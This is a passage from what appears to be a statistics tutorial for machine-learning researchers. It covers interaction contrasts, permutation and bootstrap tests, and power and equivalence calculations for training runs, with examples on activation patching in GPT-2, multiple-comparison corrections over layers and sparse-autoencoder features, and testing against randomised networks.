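| Aligned rank transform | 0.002 |

The methods don't all test the same null hypothesis. The first two are about mean projections, which the researcher claimed to compare. Using plain ranks or normal quantiles changes the scale of the data, and the interaction is smaller on those scales. ART is meant to test the interaction on the original scale, but its p-value is unreliable here because the cells have very different variances.

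### Permutation and bootstrap tests

In a permutation test on two groups, the researcher can shuffle the group labels. But shuffling all four labels among the 24 runs would test whether the data or the checkpoint has any effect at all. Under the null hypothesis of no interaction, both may still have main effects, so runs from different cells aren't interchangeable.

The usual workaround is to estimate the two main effects, subtract them from each run, shuffle what remains among the cells, and recalculate the contrast each time. There are about 2.3 trillion ways to divide 24 runs into four labelled groups of six, so she would draw some at random. The p-value is only approximate, because she estimates the main effects from the same runs. Shuffling also spreads the large deviations of the target runs at A over all four cells. Using the t statistic with Welch's standard error instead of the raw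 contrast reduces this problem, but may not eliminate it with only six runs per cell.

An exact test is available when one factor varies within runs. In the ablation example, each run's change is a single number, so the researcher can apply the ordinary two-group permutation test to the twelve changes.

For a bootstrap interval, she resamples the runs within each of the four cells and recalculates the contrast. The 95% percentile interval would extend from about 0.43 to 1.37, nearly the same as Welch's 90% interval. It is again too narrow because there are so few runs.

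### Interactions inside the network

Researchers also use "interaction" for parts of a network whose effects depend on one another. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that activation patching measures such interactions even when researchers don't intend it to.

Let a be a clean prompt and a′ a corrupted one, and let M be a component such as an attention head. Everything the component adds to the residual stream depends on the prompt, and so does everything that reaches later layers by another route, which they call the bypass. With patching, a researcher can set the two separately and measure an output Y in all four combinations:

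| | M from the clean prompt | M from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass from the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Bypass from the corrupted prompt | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

The difference within the first row is the natural indirect effect (NIE), the loss in output when the researcher corrupts one component of a clean run. The difference within the second row is the pure indirect effect (PIE), the gain when she restores one component of a corrupted run. The interaction is

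INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

INT is the same interaction contrast, with the two sources of activation as factors. Most studies report only the NIE, which equals PIE + INT, so their results don't show how much of a component's apparent importance depends on activations in the rest of the network.

INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects on the output simply add up. They add up, for example, if everything after the component is linear, apart from a constant, between the four states. To see how a curve creates an interaction, suppose the output is the square of the total input, the component contributes 1 when clean, the bypass contributes 2, and both contribute 0 when corrupted. The four outputs are 9, 4, 1 and 0, so NIE = 5, PIE = 1 and INT = 4. In general, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove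 that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four states. In the example, this is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters, because a small change to the prompt makes both δ_M and δ_B small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task where the prompts differ by one word. On indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced all the names with different ones. With all the names replaced, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was only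 0.15.

They then looked at individual heads, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with different names. An earlier study had identified 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for this task and worked out their roles. The table gives the effects on the logit difference between the right and wrong names, with ranks among all 144 heads in brackets. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
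|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | Keeps the copying heads from choosing the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |

By itself, L9H9 can raise the logit difference more than any other head, but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run lowers the difference only slightly. L8H6 and L5H5 show the opposite pattern because they matter only when other heads can use their output. Neither the PIE nor the NIE ranking is right for every purpose. The PIE ranking places eight of the nine heads that help to detect the repeated name outside the top 26, and the NIE ranking places L9H6 third from last.

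The effect of L9H6 changes sign, so this is a crossover interaction, which no monotone rescaling of the four average outputs could remove. When an effect keeps its sign, INT can depend on the output scale, as any other contrast can. For example, a component that adds the same amount to the logit difference in both rows will generally have a nonzero INT if the researcher measures probabilities instead.

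Components can also interact when a researcher patches several at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44. Those heads therefore help the model when the circuit is intact but hurt it when the circuit is corrupted, a reversal that measuring one head at a time can't reveal.

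A negative INT also doesn't identify which components compensate for a head. Four backup heads in the circuit behave much like the copying heads and have a negative INT, but three of them had about the same effect whether or not the copying heads were intact. L10H2 has an INT close to zero, yet its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the copying heads were not intact.

For one model and one pair of prompts, the four outputs are fixed numbers, so the researcher can calculate INT exactly and needs no test to show that it isn't zero. Sampling error arises when she averages INT over a sample of prompt pairs. For L9H9, the 95% interval for the mean INT is −2.281 ± 0.066, which is narrow because there are 1,000 pairs. INT still varies a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

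None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, because all the prompts went through the same GPT-2 small. To test whether her target data change a head's INT, the researcher with the 24 fine-tuned models would calculate the head's average INT in each run and compare the runs with Welch's test, with six observations per cell. Her contrast of 0.9 compares separately trained models. Its standard error of 0.261 reflects variation between seeds, and the contrast doesn't show whether the components inside any one of those models interact.

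## How many runs per cell does each claim need?

The researcher's 24 models were enough to detect an interaction of 0.9. If the true interaction had been half that size, the same experiment would have had only about a one in three chance of a significant result. If the spread is the same in every cell, an interaction contrast has twice the standard error of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size.

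### Three claims from the same four cells

If each cell has n independent runs and the run scores have the same variance σ² in every cell, each cell mean has variance σ²/n. Multiplying a mean by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variance of a sum of independent means is the sum of their variances.

The main effect of the data is the average of two simple effects, so each of the four cell means has a weight of ½ or −½. Its variance is 4 × ¼ × σ²/n = σ²/n. A simple effect is the difference between two cell means and has variance 2σ²/n. The interaction contrast gives each of the four means a weight of 1 or −1, so its variance is 4σ²/n.

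In large samples, a test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. If the estimate has variance kσ²/n and the true effect is Δ, solving for n gives

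n = 7.85 × kσ²/Δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| Claim | Variance | Runs per cell for an effect of one standard deviation | Models to train | Effect detectable with six runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | σ²/n | 8 | 32 | 1.2σ |
| Simple effect | 2σ²/n | 16 | 32 | 1.8σ |
| Interaction | 4σ²/n | 32 | 128 | 2.4σ |

The middle columns use the normal approximation. Using the t-distribution instead raises the numbers to 9, 17 and 32 runs per cell. The last column already includes this correction, which matters more when there are only six runs. A simple effect needs as many models as a main effect because it involves only two of the four cells. Each model in *Learned, Then Lost* took 9.8 hours to train. At that rate, training the 128 models for the interaction one after another would take 52 days.

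When the four cell variances are unequal, she replaces 4σ² with their sum, which is 0.408 in her data. To detect an interaction of 0.45, she would need 7.85 × 0.408/0.45², or about 16 runs per cell. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an interaction half as large, 0.225, would take about 63 runs per cell.

### Power with few runs

The normal approximation overstates power for small groups, because a test that estimates the variance uses a higher threshold. Colas and colleagues (2018) calculate power by shifting the t-distribution by the true effect divided by its standard error, then finding the fraction that lies beyond the threshold. For a two-sided test with five runs per group and an effect of one standard deviation, the normal approximation gives a power of 0.35, while the shifted t-distribution gives 0.25.

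Colas and colleagues' 2019 simulations give 0.27 for Welch's test in this case. The table shows their results for two normal populations with equal spreads.

| Runs per group | Effect of 0.5 standard deviations | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | – |
| 50 | 0.69 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.94 | – | – |

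Five runs per cell are nearly enough to detect an effect of two standard deviations, but a test with five runs per cell will miss an effect of one standard deviation almost three times out of four. Henderson and colleagues found that every deep reinforcement learning paper they reviewed used five seeds or fewer. For an effect of half a standard deviation, Colas and colleagues recommend about 100 runs per group. The sample-size formula gives 63, and their figure is higher because they tried only certain group sizes.

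Switching to a rank test doesn't help much when the data are normal. With 20 runs per group and an effect of one standard deviation, the Mann-Whitney test also had a power of 0.86. It had more power than Welch's test when both populations were log-normal and differed only by a shift (0.63 compared with 0.40, with 20 runs and a shift of half a standard deviation).

### When an interaction needs 16 times the sample

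*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. The interaction estimate also has twice the standard error of the main effect estimate, so it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many observations. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for such an interaction.

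If the main effect of the data is 20 and the interaction is half that size, the data has an effect of 25 at one checkpoint and 15 at the other, so its effect depends only a little on the checkpoint. Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the main effect a reasonable default for psychology and medicine, and in a 2023 explanation of the rule he also works through milder cases. The table adds a case where the effect reverses and a comparison with the simple effect at A.

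| Effect at A | Effect at B | Main effect | Interaction | Runs per cell, relative to the main effect | Runs per cell, relative to the effect at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times | 12.5 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same | 2 times |
| 30 | −10 | 10 | 40 | a quarter | 1.1 times |

If the data have an effect at one checkpoint and none at the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, which exactly offsets its larger standard error. The researcher suspects this pattern, so the factor of 16 would be too pessimistic for her. But she probably began with a two-cell experiment at A, and testing the interaction takes more runs than that. The last column gives the relevant comparison.

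Data Colada, a blog on research methods, illustrates this with a well-known psychology paper. The paper's first study found that people rated cartoons as funnier when they held a pen between their teeth rather than their lips. The second tested whether the effect was smaller if people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. Even if the effect disappears, the second study needs twice as many people per cell to keep the same power, and four times as many in total because it has four cells instead of two. With the same number per cell, power drops from 80% to 51%. If the effect shrinks by 70%, the second study needs four times as many people per cell. The first study had 31 people per cell, so the second should have had at least 62, but it had 21.

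Studies often have low power to detect interactions. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies in influential psychology journals and found a median power of 0.18 for an interaction of typical size.

### Getting more power from the same models

The same article tested three ways to raise power without adding participants. The most effective was a mixed design, in which one factor varies within each participant. The researcher can use this design if she can apply her second factor to a finished model, for example by ablating a direction. If a run's scores before and after the ablation correlate at ρ and have equal variances, each run's change has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With n runs per data set, the difference in mean change between the two training data sets has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.5, she needs 16 runs per data set instead of 32. Because each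 run supplies two of the four cells, she trains 32 models instead of 128. She can't use this design to compare her two starting checkpoints, because each run starts from only one.

Training the two conditions with the same seeds is a less reliable way to save runs. In two comparisons between image models that shared seeds, Knopov and Shvai found that scores from the same seed were negatively correlated (−0.23 and −0.44). For an equivalence test, the first comparison would have needed 36 models in total with a paired design and 28 with independent groups, and the second would have needed 28 and 20.

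A one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction, reduces the runs needed per cell from 32 to 25. The researcher has to commit to the direction beforehand.

The third option is a planned contrast for an effect that should appear in only one cell. It usually compares that cell with the average of the other three. It needs only 11 runs per cell for an effect of one standard deviation, but it doesn't test the interaction. Suppose the target data and checkpoint A each add 0.6 to the projection, regardless of the other factor. There is no interaction, but the cell with both exceeds the average of the others by 0.8, and with enough runs the contrast would be significant.

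### Runs for an equivalence claim

TOST establishes equivalence when the 90% interval for a difference lies within the margin ±δ. In large samples, the estimate therefore has to fall within δ − 1.645 standard errors of zero. If the true difference is zero, the estimate can miss on either side, so 80% power leaves 10% for each side. This requires δ − 1.645 SE = 1.28 SE, or δ = 2.93 SE. Knopov and Shvai give the general formula for two groups with the same variance s²:

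n ≥ 2s² × [z(1 − α) + z((1 + π)/2)]²/δ²,

where π is the intended power and z(p) is the point below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For α = 0.05 and 80% power, n is 17.1 × s²/δ². Showing that a difference is below one standard deviation therefore takes about as many runs as detecting a difference of that size.

At checkpoint B, the sum of the two variances, 0.132, replaces 2s². The formula gives 5 runs per group for a margin of 0.5, 13 for 0.3, and 114 for 0.1. These figures assume the true difference is exactly zero. If it is 0.1, the margin of 0.3 needs 21 runs per group instead of 13, and no number of runs is enough for a margin of 0.1. She would need 14 runs per cell to show that the interaction is below 0.5, again assuming it is really zero.

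For small groups, Knopov and Shvai replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom and recalculate until n stops changing. In their simulations, the predicted power was accurate to within 0.025 when it was at least 0.2 and each group had at least five runs. With three runs per group, the predictions ranged from 0.17 too low to 0.05 too high. With two, the formula predicted almost no chance of passing in cases where the test passed up to 18% of the time. The formula treats the standard error as known, but in a tiny group the runs sometimes land close together by chance, which makes the interval narrow enough to pass. Knopov and Shvai advise using five runs whenever the formula gives fewer.

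Their image experiment, with two runs per method, failed to establish equivalence at a margin of 0.01. In a simulation with the same estimated variance and no true difference, two runs per method established equivalence only about 3% of the time, so the failure gives very little information about the methods. If there is no true difference, the formula gives 12 runs per method for 80% power. If the true difference equals the observed 0.0056, 12 runs give only 36% power, and 80% power requires about 42.

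The figure of 12 is very uncertain because the variance comes from four runs. The approximate 95% interval for that variance corresponds to needing from 4 to more than 3,000 runs per method.

### A check on a thousand seeds

Knopov and Shvai also tested the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of models and ran TOST on their accuracies. Since all the models were trained the same way, the true difference between the groups was zero. A minority of seeds produced much worse models, so this was a harder test than one on simulated normal data.

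At a margin of 1.73 percentage points, the formula gives 12 runs per group and a predicted power of 83%. The test succeeded in 79% of the draws. With five runs per group, the predicted power was 12%, but the test succeeded in 38% of the draws because small groups rarely contained one of the bad seeds, so their spread looked too small. To measure the rate of false equivalence claims, Knopov and Shvai added the margin to every score in one group. That rate stayed close to 5% and never exceeded 5.5%.

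The number of runs needed varies widely between outcomes. Given the spreads of the 25 BERT copies described earlier, showing that two recipes perform equally to within one percentage point takes 636 runs per recipe on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but only 5 on SST-2, a test of whether a review is positive. RTE still requires 27 runs per recipe when the margin is five points.

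Both figures assume that the two recipes perform equally well, and real comparisons can need many more runs. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on SST-2 using all 25 pretrained models. The difference was 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01, so the equivalence test narrowly failed at a margin of one point. The formula gives 6 runs per learning rate if the true difference is zero, but 116 if it is 0.84. On a third task, MNLI, the difference was 0.40 points and the test passed. With only two of the 25 pairs, it would have passed for 28% of the possible choices, compared with 67% for three pairs and 99% for five.

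### Planning from a pilot

All these formulas need a variance, which the researcher usually has to estimate from a pilot, a small preliminary experiment. Knopov and Shvai tried this on the thousand classifiers, drawing five runs per group as a pilot. They put the estimated variance into the equivalence formula and then drew new groups of the resulting size. They aimed for 80% power but achieved 66% at the wider margin and 60% at a margin of one point.

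About two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often below the true value than above it, and only occasionally far above. Another is that ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. The variance problem also affects normal data, where the same procedure achieved only 72% and 69%.

An upper confidence bound on the variance works better. With two groups of five, the pooled variance has eight degrees of freedom, and its one-sided 80% upper bound is 1.74 times the estimate. Using this bound in the formula raised the achieved power to 80% at the wider margin and 78% at the narrower one. It also raised the average number of runs, including the pilot, from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one. The bound assumes normal data, and on these skewed accuracies it exceeded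 the true variance in only 61% of the pilots, so these power figures may not carry over to other outcomes.

Suppose the researcher uses her 24 models as a pilot for a new experiment to detect an interaction of 0.45. Her estimate of the contrast's variance has 10.6 degrees of freedom, so the 80% bound is about 1.6 times the estimate. She should therefore plan for about 25 runs per cell instead of 16. She should leave the pilot runs out of the final test because their scores determine how many further runs she trains, and the usual error rates don't account for that.

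A pilot is a poor source for the effect size. If she planned on the observed interaction of 0.9, the formula would give four runs per cell. If the true interaction were 0.45, that experiment would have a power of little more than 20%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that preliminary estimates are noisy and that researchers tend to follow up the ones that look impressive, which are mostly too large. They recommend trying several plausible effect sizes from outside the data, such as from earlier studies. A common alternative is to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, but they point out that the true effect may be even smaller.

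### Why significant estimates are too large

An underpowered experiment often misses real effects and usually exaggerates the ones it finds. In her experiment, the contrast has a standard error of 0.261, so an estimated interaction has to reach about 0.58 to be significant. If the true interaction is 0.45, every significant estimate with that standard error is at least 28% too large. Estimates near 0.45 aren't significant, and authors are less likely to report them.

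Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. For normally distributed estimates with a known standard error, it depends only on how many standard errors the true effect is from zero:

| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | practically none |
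| 2.0 | 52% | 1.4 | practically none |
| 1.0 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 3.5 | 4% |

The last row is Gelman's example of an interaction half the size of the main effect. If a paper reports such an interaction because it was significant, the estimate will average about three and a half times the true size.

Gelman and Carlin apply this to a study of 2,972 people that linked parents' attractiveness to the sex of their first child. The most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and the others 48%, a difference of 8 percentage points with p = 0.015. Other research on birth ratios suggests that any true difference is well below one point. Even if it were one point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. A sample of almost 3,000 can be far too small if the effect is tiny.

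### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, some authors calculate the power their test would have had if the true effect equalled the observed one. If this "observed power" is high, they take the result as evidence of no effect. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and some statistical software reports observed power automatically.

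The p-value determines observed power, so observed power adds no information. For a two-sided test with a known standard error, p-values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 correspond to observed powers of about 10%, 25%, 50% and 80%, so a non-significant result never has high observed power. At checkpoint B, p is 0.52 and observed power is about 10%. Both values reflect how close the estimate is to zero relative to its standard error.

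The reasoning can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a second experiment at B found the same difference of 0.1 with half the standard error. Its p-value would be lower, at about 0.18, so it would give more evidence against a difference of zero. But its observed power would be higher, at about 27%, so by this argument it would give stronger support for zero. The second experiment would give a tighter upper limit on the effect, but the researcher can read that from its confidence interval.

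Another version of the argument wrongly treats a nonsignificant result as ruling out any effect that the experiment had a high chance of detecting. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255, which is just short of significance. The test had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data are compatible with an effect of 4. The power calculation does not account for the estimate being 2 rather than zero. Hoenig and Heisey recommend using confidence intervals and equivalence tests to judge which effects the data rule out.

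Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some uses of observed effect sizes in power calculations, but agrees that observed power for a single test is often uninformative. Gelman and Carlin recommend a calculation after the experiment, especially when a result is significant. They take the assumed effect from outside the data, so their calculation can show what the p-value doesn't, such as how much a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

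## How does searching many layers, heads or features change the result?

The researcher chose one layer and one direction before fine-tuning. Suppose she had instead measured the projection at all 32 layers of the model and run a test at each, with α = 0.05. If the target data made no difference anywhere and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81.

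If no layer had a real effect, testing 32 layers at a significance threshold of 0.05 would give 1.6 false positives on average. Searches over smaller components involve more tests. At the same threshold, GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would give about seven false positives. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few feature directions out of thousands. An SAE may have 32,000 features, which would give about 1,600 false positives.

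Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. If the 32 layers behaved like four blocks of eight identical layers, the chance of at least one false positive would drop to 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%. The average number of significant layers would still be 1.6, because a single chance result would make all eight layers in its block significant, which could look like strong agreement.

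### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction tests each of m hypotheses at α/m. The chance of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of the individual tests' chances of a false positive, so it stays at or below α no matter how the tests are correlated.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the method reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most m − m₀ hypotheses, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. Bonferroni's argument then applies to the m₀ true hypotheses.

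The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all significant results. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most iα/m, and rejects that hypothesis and every one with a lower p-value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. Here are the three methods applied to invented p-values for five attention heads:

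| Rank | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One head is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini-Hochberg for exploratory work, where missing real effects is often the greater concern.

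The false discovery rate is the share of discoveries that are false positives, averaged over repeated experiments. Even when that average is kept to 10%, the share in any one set of discoveries can be higher. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the rate with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that have no link of their own to the outcome. The paper goes too far in suggesting that researchers can then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

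The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them by claim. Its main claims involve sixteen combinations of model, dataset and software. Seven were significant without correction, and six were still significant after Holm's correction.

### Too few runs to pass the threshold

When each of 32 layers is tested, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/32 = 0.0016. With five runs per group, an exact Mann-Whitney test can't give a p-value below 0.008, so no layer can pass even if the groups separate completely at every layer. The minimum p-value falls to 0.0022 with six runs per group, which is still too high, and to 0.0006 with seven, which is low enough. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so it fails in the same cases.

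Results can pass the Benjamini-Hochberg correction only if the groups separate completely at several layers. The minimum is six layers with five runs per group, or two layers with six runs per group. Correlation between layers makes complete separation at several layers more likely, whether or not the effect is real.

Welch's test has no minimum p-value, but its p-value at checkpoint A, 0.004, would also not be significant after correction. For a simple effect of one standard deviation, correcting for 32 layers raises the number of runs needed for 80% power from about 16 per cell to about 32. If the researcher can name one layer in advance, she doesn't need the extra runs.

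### Permuting the maximum

The permutation method for combining several tests can also correct for a search over layers, without dividing α. The researcher relabels the twelve runs at A in all 924 ways, using the same labels at every layer. For each relabelling, she calculates t at all 32 layers and records the largest absolute value. A layer's corrected p-value is the share of relabellings whose maximum is at least as large as that layer's observed |t|.

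Each run keeps its 32 values together, so the maxima reflect the correlation between layers. The smallest possible p-value is still 2/924, or 2/252 with five runs per group, so a significant result is possible where Bonferroni rules it out. She should use t rather than U, because U takes its most extreme value whenever the groups separate completely, and every layer has some relabelling that does this. Unequal spreads like those at A can still mislead the test.

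In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied this idea to about 32,000 features of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They generated 100 answers to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical prompts, such as requests for recipes. For each feature, they compared the mean activation in 1,633 introspective answers that used words like "consciousness" with the mean in 1,994 practical answers. The largest difference was 31.55.

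They then shuffled the answers among the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, with 95% of them between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55. The smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201, just under 0.005. The feature they mainly studied had a difference of 11.87, also far above the range of the maxima.

Shuffling individual answers treats them as independent, although 100 answers share each prompt. This makes the shuffled maxima too small. Shuffling whole prompts would be safer, and 40 prompts can be divided in billions of ways. The result would probably still hold, because the gap is so large.

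### Selecting and testing on the same data

If the researcher tests only the layer with the largest difference, she has still searched all 32. If the layers are independent and none has an effect, the smallest of the 32 p-values has a median of about 0.02. The estimated effect is also biased upward. With a standard error of 0.21, the largest of the 32 differences would average about 0.44 even with no true effect, which is nearly half the effect she found at A.

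*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this bias in models of brain recordings. For 36 combinations of model, benchmark and initialisation, it compared choosing the best layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Using the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and up to 0.191. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer beat the model's output when chosen on the test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In eleven others, an intermediate layer still beat the output when chosen on validation data. The largest of these advantages also appeared in the same model with random weights, so it came from the architecture, not training.

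The bias is small when the best layers perform almost equally. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model, so choosing a different one of the three would hardly have changed the result.

Searching for a direction is far more likely to produce a spurious difference, because there are so many possible directions. Suppose there are n runs per group, each run's average activation vector has d independent entries with equal variance, and the training data make no difference. If the researcher subtracts the two group means and projects the same runs onto the result, the groups will be about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. With 2,000 entries and six runs per group, that is 26 standard deviations. Real activations have correlated entries, but even 50 independent entries would give a gap of four standard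 deviations.

The usual remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. For a claim about one fixed model, a researcher can divide the prompts. For a claim about training, she has to divide the runs, because a chance pattern across seeds would appear in both halves of the prompts. If she has six runs per group and uses two for selection, only four per group remain for the test, and the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.029. She could instead choose the layer using the models from checkpoint B and test it on those from A, or use all the runs in a permutation test that repeats the entire search for each relabelling of the runs.

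Some papers only partly separate selection from testing. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) tests its predictions on new items but chose which layers to use in an earlier scan, so the held-out items don't fully test that choice, as the paper acknowledges. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides its examples into odd and even rows and keeps effects that have the same sign in both halves. With no real effect, the signs would still agree half the time, and examples from the same template can end up in both halves.

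A stricter approach leaves some data untouched until every decision is final. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used 2,121 of its 4,242 cases for all development and reserved the rest for one final run.

### A significant result from a random network

Even after a proper correction for multiple comparisons, a small p-value may reject a hypothesis that nobody believed. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a permutation test to show that at least one feature responds differently to philosophical answers than to recipes, which is unsurprising. Their steering experiments are more informative.

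*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon with MRI while showing it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the main components of each layer's activations were then tested for correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05.

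A correction would probably remove those correlations. In the same paper, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen. That success is real, but it doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. Even a network with random weights passes on information about the words in its input, and those words reveal the sentiment.

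The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with seeds, data or settings, or lacks a correction | Six other seeds give a different effect |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | No single direction captures the concept |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits reproduce the output |
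| Mismatch with the claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | A probe finds information that the network never uses |

It describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data can't solve it. Suppose two components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Setting A to 1 distinguishes the two circuits, because the output is then always 1, whereas under the circuit with only B it would still follow X.

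### Testing against randomised networks

The paper proposes dealing with the random-network problem by using a computational null, which is a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and counts the number, k, that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1), as in a permutation test with random relabellings.

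With 100 random networks and 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict places' locations from their names. The token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers on top reduced this to 38%. The final trained layers clearly beat that baseline.

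Testing each of BERT's twelve layers separately requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could pass a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. At least 239 random networks would be needed for a layer to pass. Recording the best layer's accuracy in each random network avoids the need for this correction.

### An earlier attempt with circuits

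Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already tested circuits against random alternatives. They also defined three strict tests for an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
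- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a randomly added one, with a Bonferroni correction over the connections.

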